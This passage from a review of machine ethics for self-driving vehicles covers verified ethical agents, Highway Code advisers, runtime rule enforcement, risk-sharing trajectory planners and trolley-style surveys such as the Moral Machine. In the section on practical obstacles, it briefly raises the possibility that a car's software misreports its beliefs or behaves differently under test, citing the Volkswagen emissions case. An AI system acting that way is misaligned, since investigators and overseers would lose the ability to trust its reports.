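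The method can also handle some situations that nobody wrote a rule for. If the van starts to smoke and the planner detects the danger, it can label waiting as a risk to people's lives, and the car will cross. But this depends entirely on the label. The planner also needs a threshold for how narrow a gap endangers a cyclist, and the agent will treat every gap below it alike, whether it is a metre or a few centimetres. Much of the moral judgement therefore happens in the planner, before the agent compares the options.

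### What the proof establishes

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property in every case its model allows. Dennis and colleagues used model checking, in which software explores every state that the modelled system can reach and looks for one where the property fails. According to Dennis, they varied the aircraft cases in three ways:

- they left the plans unnamed and tried every combination of concerns that the plans might violate;
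- they fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available, to check, for example, that the aircraft landed on a road only if it could not land in a field;
- they fixed the plans and consequences but varied which plans succeeded.

For the head-on case, the model checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds to check each of four properties. Together, the checks showed that if the chosen plan violated a concern, every untried plan violated one at least as serious. This is slightly weaker than proving that the agent always picks the best plan. An agent that tried the emergency landing before returning to base would also have passed, because both plans risk the same worst violation. Dennis and colleagues write that checking similar properties can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan.

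The 2016 article claims that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". *Formal Raising*, a paper from October 2026, describes the same result as the agent choosing the most ethical plan under a specified policy. The proof therefore takes the agent's beliefs, the list of plans, the labels and the ranking as given and does not show that any of them is right.

The published code for the brake-failure case illustrates the problem. It numbers the concerns in the opposite order from the text, giving damage to the agent's own aircraft a 4 and a collision with a crewed aircraft a 1. In the text, higher numbers are worse, so an agent with this ranking would go straight on towards the crewed aircraft, and model checking would confirm that it had obeyed its policy. The error is probably only in the printed listing, since the prototype turned left.

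One remedy is to ask the people affected to approve the ranking, but Dennis and Fisher argue that this is not enough. They programmed a smart home with the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The home had to evacuate people from a fire in the dark. Its designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to find their way out, so evacuating them meant using a bad effect to achieve a good one, and the program ruled it out. Each line of the program had looked reasonable, and the researchers could not at first agree on how to fix it.

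Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking both that the program follows its ethical theory and that it does the right thing in specific scenarios, for example that the home always evacuates people in a fire. For the car behind the van, a useful check of the second kind would be that it never squeezes past a cyclist when it can safely wait. Model checking would have found the fault in step 5, but only if somebody had thought to include that check.

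### From aircraft to cars

Work on road vehicles has concentrated more on traffic law than on ethical choice. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes an early car agent that kept to the left-hand lane except to overtake, as UK rules require. The researchers proved that a simpler version, with only cruise control, accelerated only when it believed it was a safe distance from the car in front. Whether that belief was correct depended on the sensors.

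*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes RoTRA, a program that advises driverless cars on the UK Highway Code. Its developers went through all 307 rules of the Code, left out those that make no sense for a driverless car, such as the one against tinted glasses, and split others into parts. This gave them 313 rules in the programming language Prolog. A car sends RoTRA a list of beliefs and intentions, and RoTRA returns every action whose conditions are on the list. It labels each action "must" if the law requires it, or "should" if the Code only recommends it. For example, if a car has left its fog lights on in clear air, RoTRA advises that it must turn them off.

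Collenette and colleagues tested RoTRA on two simulated cars that were both trying to finish quickly. One obeyed all the advice, while the other, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "musts". Both stopped at traffic lights, but the second stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers would have failed it in a driving test, because the Code also requires drivers to show consideration for others. RoTRA lists consideration as a "must", but the car had no instructions for what that meant in practice. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates the Code's rules for junctions into a form that both people and computers can read, likewise reports that some terms are too nuanced for a car to apply as a person would.

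RoTRA does not check whether its recommendations conflict, and the car makes the final decision. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes finding conflicts between traffic rules mathematically and turning the rules into plans for a BDI agent. Collenette and colleagues suggest that an ethical reasoner could treat RoTRA's advice as one consideration among several, because a driver may break nearly all the Code's rules when ethically necessary. In the blocked-lane example, RoTRA could supply the label for crossing the solid line, while another component assessed the danger to the cyclist.

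Alves, Dennis and Fisher sketch a design for a road vehicle with a separate ethical adviser in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*. They had not yet implemented it. The adviser gives 10 points for keeping other road users safe, 10 for keeping passengers safe and 9 for obeying traffic rules. In one example, a pedestrian hurries across the road while the car has a green light. The pedestrian's safety scores 10 and the traffic rule scores 9, so the adviser recommends braking. If another car is close behind, braking may endanger the passengers. The scores then tie at 10, and the adviser asks a human to take over.

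In both examples, the result depends heavily on the encoding. In the UK, a green light permits drivers to go if the way is clear but does not oblige them to, so braking for the pedestrian breaks no rule. The tie arises because any danger to the passengers is counted as equal to any danger to the pedestrian, even though being hit from behind in a car is usually much less serious than being hit on foot. A human could not take over quickly enough to help.

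### Enforcing social and ethical rules at run time

A newer approach is to write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms as "SLEEC rules". Each rule has a default and a series of exceptions, in the form "if this happens, do that, unless something else is true, in which case do another thing". Developers and other experts derive the rules from general principles such as privacy and avoiding harm.

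De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) developed software that enforces such rules while a machine is running, and presented it in April in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. Their scenario is a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. The scenario has nine rules, which the researchers revised after interviewing four academic experts. Under one rule, the robot shares a patient's medical data with anyone who asks, unless the patient has not consented or the person has no right to see it. In those cases, the robot refuses and explains why.

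The software turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "the room is too warm", and checks the rules against them. If a rule applies, the software sends the robot tasks that override its existing plan. The rules are in a separate file, so people can change them without rewriting the rest of the software.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with random conditions, and the software produced the expected instruction every time. It added an average delay of 76 milliseconds and never more than 104. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers about 1.5 m in 76 milliseconds. That delay would matter in an emergency but not behind a parked van. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of the total. The evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was about 15 milliseconds for an artificial set about as large as Autocar, an existing set of 39 rules.

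In these tests, the researchers gave a small wheeled robot simulated conditions, so they did not check whether a robot could recognise the conditions for itself. They also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, without the time limits that some rules contain. They derived the expected answers from the rules, so the perfect score means that the software follows its rules, as the aircraft agent follows its ranking.

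The rule for exercise sessions shows why this matters. If a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. There are exceptions if the patient has done too few repetitions, has already received encouragement, or has a physical problem. For a physical problem, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse. But each exception takes effect only if all the earlier ones hold too, so if a patient finishes every repetition and then feels pain, the robot would show the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they expect other software to deal with severe problems. A car with the same kind of rule might ignore smoke from a van until it had waited a full minute, because the exception for smoke came second.

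De Sanctis and colleagues list the principles behind each rule, such as dignity and autonomy, but the robot does not use them to decide. People weighed the principles when they wrote and ordered the exceptions. The robot is therefore closer to an implicit ethical agent than the aircraft, which compares its plans by the concerns they violate. The robot's rules do, however, cover more of ordinary morality.

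### Who supplies the ranking?

The designers of an agent like Ethan supply a separate ranking for each context, such as landing or taxiing. Dennis and colleagues assume that the designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time.

This assumption fits flight phases well but not streets. For driving near a school, engineers might rank endangering a child as worse than delaying other traffic. For emergency scenes, they might rank blocking an ambulance as worse than delaying other traffic. If an ambulance arrives outside a school, neither ranking can be used to decide whether endangering a child is worse than blocking the ambulance. Waymo's school bus problem was a conflict of this kind. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge the problem of overlapping contexts and leave it for later work. Until somebody solves it, engineers have to foresee which contexts can overlap,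 much the same task they face with fixed rules.

### Practical obstacles

Dennis and Fisher argue in their 2018 survey that explicit ethical agents would be hard to build even if philosophers agreed on the right ranking. In most of the case studies they reviewed, the agent either gathered evidence in very simple ways or was given the facts. Different concerns also need different kinds of evidence. A simulation can predict whether a car will hit a cyclist, but it is little help in judging whether a robot is interfering with somebody's freedom.

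Time is another obstacle, since a committee's adviser can take minutes and a vehicle may have only a fraction of a second. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that model checkers could not keep up with changing situations in real time. Engineers can avoid this by doing the proofs before deployment, as Dennis and colleagues did, but the vehicle must still gather evidence and label its plans while driving. The care robot's 76-millisecond delay did not include the time needed to recognise what was happening around it.

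A vehicle may also need to look for better options when all the available ones are bad. Numerical optimisation could balance many concerns at once, but Dennis and Fisher warn that it makes decisions harder to explain and verify. They propose a separate component to assess each concern, such as safety or privacy, and an arbiter that compares the results using readable rules. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from the components that supply its evidence. Dennis and Fisher say that this design does not itself solve any of the problems they list.

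False beliefs remain the most serious weakness. If an agent like Ethan mistook a crash for a side impact, as the Cruise taxi did, it could drag a pedestrian without violating anything that engineers had proved about it. Investigators could use a record of the agent's beliefs to tell whether a car broke a rule because it was mistaken or because it ignored the rule, as Collenette and colleagues point out. This works only if the car reports its beliefs truthfully, and they cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test, as a reason not to assume it will.

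True-or-false statements also make it hard to express uncertainty, such as a small chance that somebody is under the car. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied a version of this problem in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, using a robot that tries to stop a person from falling into a hole. They proved that the person would never fall in if the robot could always find a safe path to anyone it believed to be in danger. Because a real robot cannot always find such a path, they also calculated the probability of a fall. An agent that only labels plans as "risks harming a person" or "does not" cannot use that probability when it chooses a plan.

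## How can a vehicle share out risk among road users?

Unlike an agent that only labels its plans, a planner that calculates risk can distinguish a remote danger from a likely one. It can also compare the danger to one person with the danger to another, in ordinary driving and in emergencies.

### Risk without a crash

When a self-driving car is between a cyclist and a lorry, moving towards the cyclist makes a collision with the cyclist more likely, and the cyclist would suffer most of the harm. Moving towards the lorry puts more of the risk on the car's own passengers, because the lorry is much heavier than the car. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* to show that a car's position in its lane shifts risk between people, even if nobody is hurt. Speed also shifts risk. For example, slowing down beside a parked van protects a child who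 might step out from behind it, but delays everyone in the car.

These differences in risk are tiny on any one trip but add up over a fleet. If passing a little closer raises the chance of hitting a cyclist by one in ten million, and the fleet passes cyclists 100 million times a year, about ten more cyclists will be hit each year, even though no single pass would look like a decision to hit anyone.

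For years, companies have considered how a vehicle could share out risk. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent in which a car moves away from a large vehicle on one side, even if this brings it closer to a small one on the other. The patent also allows the car to give vulnerable road users more room. Other patents, from Google and later Waymo, describe scoring each possible action by multiplying the size of each bad outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The patents do not show that any car in service drives this way.

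### Putting a number on each path

A planner developed at the Technical University of Munich makes these choices openly. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe four steps:

1. The planner generates many possible trajectories (paths with a speed at each point) and estimates the risk that each would impose on every road user.
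2. It sorts them by validity. It may use a trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if no valid one exists.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available category.
4. It follows the cheapest one for a single time step and then starts again.

The risk to a person is R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would cause them, on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). A neural network predicts where each road user is likely to be at each moment, and the planner estimates p by calculating how likely the car is to be in the same place at the same time.

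The harm depends mainly on how suddenly the collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The researchers used American crash records to fit one set of constants for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit.

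Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 5 m/s and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The formula gives a Δv of about 4.7 m/s for the cyclist and 0.3 m/s for the car. The collision is therefore much worse for the cyclist, even before the model accounts for the cyclist's lack of a metal shell.

A collision may be possible at several moments along a trajectory. The planner takes the highest value of p × H across these moments rather than the sum, because the chances of collision are not independent.

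Ranking options by probability multiplied by harm is already an ethical choice. Krügel and Uhl compare a 1 in 2 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 3 chance that two people die. The first option has fewer expected deaths, 0.5 against 0.67, but the second is more likely to leave everybody alive.

### Five principles

The cost of a valid trajectory is the sum of its costs for risk, comfort and progress. If no trajectory is valid, the planner considers only risk. The risk cost combines four principles:

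J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- **Total risk:** J_B is the average risk to all road users. The number of people is the same for every trajectory, so the lowest average also means the lowest total.
- **Equality:** J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over every pair.
- **Protection of the worst off:** J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
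- **Responsibility:** J_R adds up each person's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility for it, from 0 to just under 1. Subtracting it makes the planner give less weight to the risk of people who created the danger.

The fifth principle is the cap on acceptable risk in step 2. This cap can rule out overtaking a cyclist when the car could stay behind.

To assign responsibility, the planner works out everywhere a road user could legally and physically go. If a road user would have to break a traffic rule and leave that area for a collision to happen, they are partly responsible. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a small share of the responsibility because heavy, fast vehicles make the road more dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that this calculation cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

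They also write that the planner will never try to increase a responsible person's risk without some benefit. The formula as printed does not guarantee this, because J_B is an average and J_R is a sum. With four road users, J_B adds a quarter of each person's risk to the cost, while J_R subtracts half the risk of someone who is half responsible, so the planner would lower the cost by endangering that person. Dividing J_R by the number of road users fixes the problem.

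The 2021 paper explains why no single principle is enough. A vehicle that considered only equality would choose two certain deaths over a 1% chance of a scratch for one person and no risk to the other. One that considered only the worst off would choose near-fatal injuries for a whole crowd over a 1% chance that one person dies. Minimising total risk avoids both absurd results but doesn't account for who bears the risk.

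### When the principles disagree

Suppose a car has two options that affect three people. The risks are far higher than in normal traffic, to keep the numbers simple.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.09, 0, 0 | |
| Total risk | 0.12 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Average difference between two people | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Highest risk to anyone | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1 |

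A vehicle that minimises total risk chooses option 2, in which one person carries all the risk and the other two carry none. A vehicle that protects the worst off chooses option 1, although its total risk is higher.

A planner could add the average risk to the highest risk and choose the option with the lowest total. With equal weights, the total is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 for option 1 and 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.12 for option 2, so the car takes option 1. It takes option 2 only if the average counts more than five times as much as the highest risk. A cap of 0.05 on the highest risk would exclude option 2 whatever the weights.

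The Munich planner may choose differently because its worst-off term uses the greatest harm instead of the greatest risk. Suppose each person in option 1 has a 5% chance of a harm of 0.8, and the person in option 2 has a 30% chance of a harm of 0.3. The risks are still 0.04 and 0.09. With equal weights, γ = 1 and no cap, the total is now 0.04 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.84 for option 1 and 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.3 = 0.39 for option 2. The planner takes option 2, which has the lower total, and avoids the small chance of a severe injury. Either version could reasonably be described as protecting the worst off.

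### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. Some scenarios reproduced recorded traffic and others were designed to be dangerous. The researchers compared the ethical planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They weighted the ethical planner's principles equally but left out responsibility, because the other road users followed set paths and did not react to the car.

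Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one for every group. The results for the ethical and selfish planners were as follows:

- The self-driving car faced about the same risk with either.
- Other road users faced less risk with the ethical planner.
- Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most from the ethical planner but still carried more risk than other groups, because a collision injures them more.

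The injuries in simulated crashes broadly matched this, except that the ethical and selfish planners caused about the same total harm to other road users. There were few crashes to compare. The university announced in a press release (TUM, 2023) that it would next test the software on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the car's perspective. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planned path is available to its own software but not to the other driver, so the manoeuvre is riskier from that driver's perspective. The planner they propose estimates risk from both perspectives and can minimise the car's risk, other people's risk or the average of the two.

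The researchers tested the method in 683 simulated scenarios. Minimising the average risk raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the selfish setting, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At one junction, the car on the selfish setting turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the car that minimised the average risk waited. Minimising only other people's risk worked worst, because it put the car in much more danger and did not consistently make others much safer than minimising the average did. As in the Munich tests, the other vehicles did not react. The researchers also set by hand how well other drivers could predict the car.

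Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich terms for total risk, equality and greatest harm to train a neural network in simulation. It learned from 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios, and they tested it on 75 new ones. With the strictest limit on risk during training, the results were:

| Trained to consider | Average risk to others | Average risk to own car |
|---|---|---|
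| Everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Only its own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| No separate risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |

The difference between the first two rows is smaller than the variation between scenarios. With the loosest limit, the network that accounted only for its own car's risk kept that car slightly safer than the one that accounted for everyone's. In one scenario, the car was behind a cyclist and oncoming traffic was heavy. The network with no risk cost tried to overtake through a small gap, while the one that accounted for everyone's risk stayed back. Li and Okhrin assumed that the car could perceive its surroundings accurately, which makes sharing out risk much easier than it would be on a street.

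### The gaps people choose

Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Each person saw one of 29 situations and could move the car to any of 99 positions. A collision was least likely in the middle position, and its probability rose steeply towards either side. Participants were told to assume that any collision would kill everybody involved.

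On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, accepting a higher chance of a collision to make the worst collision less likely. The effect was modest. Raising the ratio of passengers from 2:1 to 3:1, for example, moved the car about two positions. When each side had one person, people gave a cyclist slightly more room than someone in a car, but that difference could be due to chance. When the other vehicle carried more people, they moved the car towards the cyclist.

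Participants positioned the car in much the same way when they imagined riding in it, even though leaving the middle increased their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 participants, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the car. The positioning results contrast with life-and-death surveys in which people preferred to ride in cars that protected them whatever the harm to others. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) also found that people's choices in dilemmas depended on how risky they thought the options were.

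Participants moved a picture of a car and took no real risk, so the result may overstate people's generosity. Krügel and Uhl (2022) report in the preprint that 4,104 people took part, but the analysis included only the 44% who answered both control questions correctly. They may have been better at thinking about probabilities than the general public.

A car could not easily follow these preferences anyway, because it usually cannot tell how many people are in another vehicle. Krügel and Uhl suggest that connected cars could share this information. A car might then give a cyclist less room when a full minibus is passing on the other side.

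### Uncertain estimates

Errors in the car's estimates can change who bears the risk. In the worked example, option 2 has the lower total because the planner estimates one person's risk at 0.09. If the true risk is 0.13, option 1 is better on every measure in the table. A planner that consistently underestimates how often cyclists swerve would give every cyclist too little room, even though the distribution looked fair by its own estimates.

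The Munich planner's probabilities account only for uncertainty about where other people will go. The 2021 paper lists other sources of error, such as sensor noise, mistaken identification and areas hidden from the sensors. It also points out that a car can estimate its own risk from every nearby vehicle, but other people's risk only from a collision with itself. Its passengers can therefore seem to be in more danger than everyone else, and an equality rule would shift risk away from them unless engineers corrected for this.

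Tolksdorf and colleagues make their car more cautious when other drivers are less able to predict it. In a merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict it well, and otherwise slowed down for a wider one. This protects people who have not noticed the car, but may give less space to drivers who pay attention.

### The helmet problem

A familiar objection to minimising harm is that it penalises people for protecting themselves. Suppose a car passes between two cyclists, with a 1% chance of hitting each. A collision would cause a harm of 0.8 to the cyclist without a helmet and 0.5 to the one with a helmet, so the total risk is 0.008 + 0.005 = 0.013. If the car moves slightly towards the helmeted cyclist, the chances become 0.8% and 1.2%. The total risk falls to 0.0064 + 0.006 = 0.0124, but the helmeted cyclist's risk rises by a fifth.

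Equality also favours this move, because it brings the two risks closer together. The principle of reducing the highest risk favours it too. Combining the principles therefore does not solve the problem.

The Munich planner leaves helmets out of its harm model, so nobody gains by taking one off. The model uses mass, speed, angle, point of impact and whether someone is in a vehicle, so it does not distinguish between two cyclists on similar bicycles. Geisslinger and colleagues also leave out age and gender, partly for legal reasons. These omissions make the harm estimates less accurate.

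The planner still treats people in cars as better protected than cyclists and may move closer to a car for that reason. This is easier to defend than moving closer to cyclists who wear helmets, because someone who chooses a car over a bicycle also brings more danger to the road, while wearing a helmet endangers nobody.

### Choosing the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend particular weights or a maximum acceptable risk, and want society to agree on them. Their equal weights do not give risk and harm equal influence. In ordinary traffic, a cyclist might face a risk of 0.0001 from a collision that would cause a harm of 0.5. If all the weights are equal and γ = 1, the greatest harm counts thousands of times more than the risk. Raising γ to 10 reduces that harm from 0.5 to about 0.001. The value of γ can therefore matter as much as the weights. In the version of the worked example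 with separate probabilities and harms, raising γ from 1 to 20 switches the choice from option 2 back to option 1.

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) that the Munich planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but that does not show that the conflict had a fair solution.

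The weights also let the car trade risk against delay. Behind the stopped van, it can choose a valid trajectory past the cyclist if that saves enough time, which a rulebook that ranked the cyclist's safety first would never allow. But if squeezing past exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, the car must wait, however long the delay, provided that waiting is valid. This cap thus rules out the dangerous squeeze that the aircraft agent's method would eventually have chosen.

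Gros and colleagues (2024) argue that people should write such goals explicitly, draw them from society's values and revise them over time. If owners chose the settings instead, the options could range from altruistic to selfish, and owners who chose more selfish settings might pay higher insurance premiums.

### Do fixed weights count as rules?

The weights do not require or forbid any particular action, though one could call them rules because engineers fix them before the car enters service. The same weights can make a car overtake one cyclist and stay behind another, depending on the traffic, the road and the speeds. The planner therefore fits the definition of moral reasoning on the spot, as does a car with a rulebook. Poszler (2024) similarly holds in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* that companies must program such decisions in advance so that vehicles can use ethical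 considerations explicitly. The cap is closer to a fixed rule, because it forbids any trajectory above a certain risk when a valid one exists.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would probably disagree and call the planner an implicit ethical agent, as they do a car with a table of utilities. The planner also cannot detect that a low total depends on treating one cyclist badly every day. But it can record the risks it estimated for each person and which principle decided the outcome. Investigators could use that record, although they would still have to check the estimates.

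Li and Okhrin use the same principles, but only to train their network. During training, the program calculates everyone's risk and penalises dangerous choices. On the road, the trained network would turn information about the traffic directly into a target speed and position, without calculating anybody's risk. It might give a cyclist as much room as the Munich planner does, but it would be closer to an implicit ethical agent.

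## What do trolley-style tests show?

Planners that distribute risk work with small probabilities, but most public argument about driverless cars has been about certain deaths. In a typical trolley-style case, a car's brakes have failed and it must either run over five pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. Researchers use such cases to find out what people prefer, to work out what is right, or to test whether a machine decides well. A case that suits one of these purposes may be useless for another. For example, a survey can show that most people would spare a child rather than a pensioner, but not that they are right or that a car that follows their preference drives well.

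### What people want cars to do

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, 2016) reports surveys in which many people thought the most moral car was the one that saved the most lives. But *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people tended to prefer riding in a car that protects them above all else.

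A law that required self-sacrificing cars could therefore lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. Suppose ordinary cars kill 100 people a year. If everybody switched to driverless cars, the number would fall to 10 with self-sacrificing cars and 15 with cars that protect their passengers first. If only 30% of drivers would accept the self-sacrificing kind, 73 people would still die each year. If 80% would accept the protective kind, the number would be 32. The argument depends on how many buyers would really refuse a self-sacrificing car, and people's answers about an imaginary purchase are weak evidence of that. It also applies less well to robotaxis, because their passengers aren't buying a car.

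People's preferences are only partly selfish. Milford and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Sui in which 460 participants were reluctant to sacrifice themselves to save five others. The participants preferred a hybrid program that limited the sacrifice of passengers but saved the greater number when only pedestrians were in danger.

The largest study of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) describes its design. A visitor sees 13 crashes and chooses between two possible outcomes for each. Two crashes test each of six features of the potential victims: age, gender, fitness, social status, number and species. The thirteenth is completely random. The program also varies whether the car must swerve, whether the victims are passengers or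 pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. It draws the victims from 20 characters, including a doctor, a criminal, a pregnant woman and a dog.

The program varies the features at random, so researchers can separate the effect of each one. Suppose visitors spare the younger group in 70% of the crashes that compare young and old people. If the two groups are equally likely to be crossing legally and equally likely to be in the car, age explains the difference.

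The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Three preferences were considerably stronger than the other six: for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and younger people over older ones. Most countries agreed on the direction of each preference but differed in its strength, and they fell into three broad clusters:

- **Western**, including most English-speaking, Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant countries, where people were more inclined to let the car stay on course;
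- **Eastern**, including most Islamic, Confucian and South Asian countries, where people had a weaker preference for the young and a stronger one for those who obeyed the law;
- **Southern**, made up of Latin America and former French colonies, where people had a stronger preference for women, the young, the fit and those of high status, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

The preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians was stronger in countries with a stronger rule of law. This is a correlation between countries, so it does not show that a stronger rule of law strengthens the preference.

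The forty million answers give precise averages, but the sample is not representative because visitors chose to take part and needed internet access. Awad and colleagues also deliberately left out any option to slow down and stop safely, so that respondents had to make a moral choice. The results therefore show whom people would spare if they had to choose, but not whether they want a car to choose victims by age or status at all. Other researchers ran a preference survey with time pressure and a third option, got different results, and questioned how far the earlier ones could be generalised.

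People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas may also differ from what they would do at the wheel. Awad and colleagues reply that they want the hypothetical answers, because engineers can program a car to do what people think best on reflection instead of copying a frightened driver's reflexes. This is a good reply to that objection, but it does not address the possibility that people would reach different conclusions if they had more options or knew that the rule would apply to their own children.

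### Who should decide

In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar used a trolley-style case to ask who should make the decision. In his tunnel problem, you are alone in a driverless car on a single-lane mountain road. A child falls in front of a narrow tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar compares this to an end-of-life decision. He argues that engineers who make it for every passenger are answering a moral question on other people's behalf, and that they should find ways to consider the user's preferences.

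The Open Roboethics Initiative, a research group, put the case to readers in an online poll. Sixty-four per cent said the car should go straight on and kill the child, and 36% said it should swerve. When asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the designer or manufacturer. Almost half of the respondents said it was easy to choose the victim.

Such a poll is weak evidence of public opinion, but it does separate disagreement about what the car should do from disagreement about who should decide. A person can believe that the car should swerve and also that no manufacturer has the right to make it do so. Millar's comparison with end-of-life decisions is less convincing. A patient who refuses treatment gives up only their own life, whereas a passenger who sets the car to go straight on gives up the child's. The comparison would fit better if only the passenger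 were at risk, for instance in a choice between two ways of hitting the wall.

### From preferences to principles

Awad and colleagues think policy experts, rather than a public vote, should decide how self-driving cars behave in crashes. But they want the experts to know what the public prefers, so that they can either follow those preferences or prepare to explain why not. Germany's expert commission, for example, agreed with most Moral Machine visitors that a car should sacrifice animals to save people. It rejected any discrimination by age, although the public largely approved of saving children at the expense of the elderly.

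In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) points out that three of the researchers who ran the experiment also helped write a proposal for automating ethical decisions by combining people's votes. Such a system would turn a description of people's opinions into a standard of conduct. LaCroix also cites Hubert Etienne's objection that it rests on what is socially acceptable instead of what is fair or right, and that opinions about these dilemmas may change quickly.

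Philosophers compare trolley cases that seem alike but provoke opposite reactions, such as the switch and the footbridge, and look for a principle that explains the difference. Patrick Lin defends this method for cars because it isolates questions such as whether the number of people killed matters and whether killing is worse than letting die. Geoff Keeling argues that a principle that solved the trolley problem would probably hold on the road too. If it is worse to use a person's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, there is no obvious reason for that to change when a computer is driving.

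In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) asks whether comparing car crashes to trolley cases helps at all. A bystander at a switch decides alone and in a moment, knowing the outcomes and facing no personal risk, whereas many people shape a car's program over years, for crashes whose outcomes are uncertain and in which the passengers may die. These differences make it unsafe to assume that a verdict about one case holds for the other. They weaken Keeling's argument less, because it applies only a principle from trolley cases to crashes and allows other considerations to outweigh it.

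More seriously, philosophers have looked for more than 40 years without finding a principle that most of them accept. Such a principle would have to explain some very odd reactions. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people think it is wrong to push the heavy man off the footbridge, but permissible to use a switch to drop him through a trapdoor onto the track. In both versions, somebody deliberately uses the man's body to stop the trolley, and it is hard to think of a morally important difference between a push and a trapdoor.

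A pessimist concludes that people's reactions to trolley cases depend on morally irrelevant features. On this view, trolley cases do not directly show how to program a car, but they give engineers a reason to distrust reactions to similar crash cases, including those the Moral Machine collected. The pessimist would have engineers start instead from more general judgements, for example that killing fewer people is better than killing more, or that people in cars should not shift their risk onto cyclists.

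One objection is that people distrust trolley cases only because the cases are artificial, and that they would judge better if given fuller descriptions of real crashes. They might, but most of the extra detail would be probabilities and guesses about what others will do, which people judge poorly. Another objection is that general judgements may only summarise reactions to particular cases. The pessimist can answer that they summarise reactions to cases of every kind, very few of which are trolley cases.

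The pessimist's advice is hard to follow when general judgements conflict. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it can hit either two people who are crossing legally or one person sitting outside a café. The car would kill fewer people by hitting the person at the café, but that person is not taking part in traffic, which is a reason to spare them. To decide how many lives outweigh a bystander's claim to be spared, people will probably imagine the case with two pedestrians, then five, then twenty, and rely on the reactions they were supposed to distrust. Knowing that those reactions can depend on something as trivial as a trapdoor may still help.

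### Dilemmas as benchmarks

A benchmark in machine learning is a set of data plus a way of scoring a program's performance on it. For image recognition, the data might be photographs with the correct labels, and the score might be the percentage that the program labels correctly. Some researchers have tested ethical programs in the same way, using dilemmas and people's answers to them as the data. A program scores well if it gives the answers most people gave.

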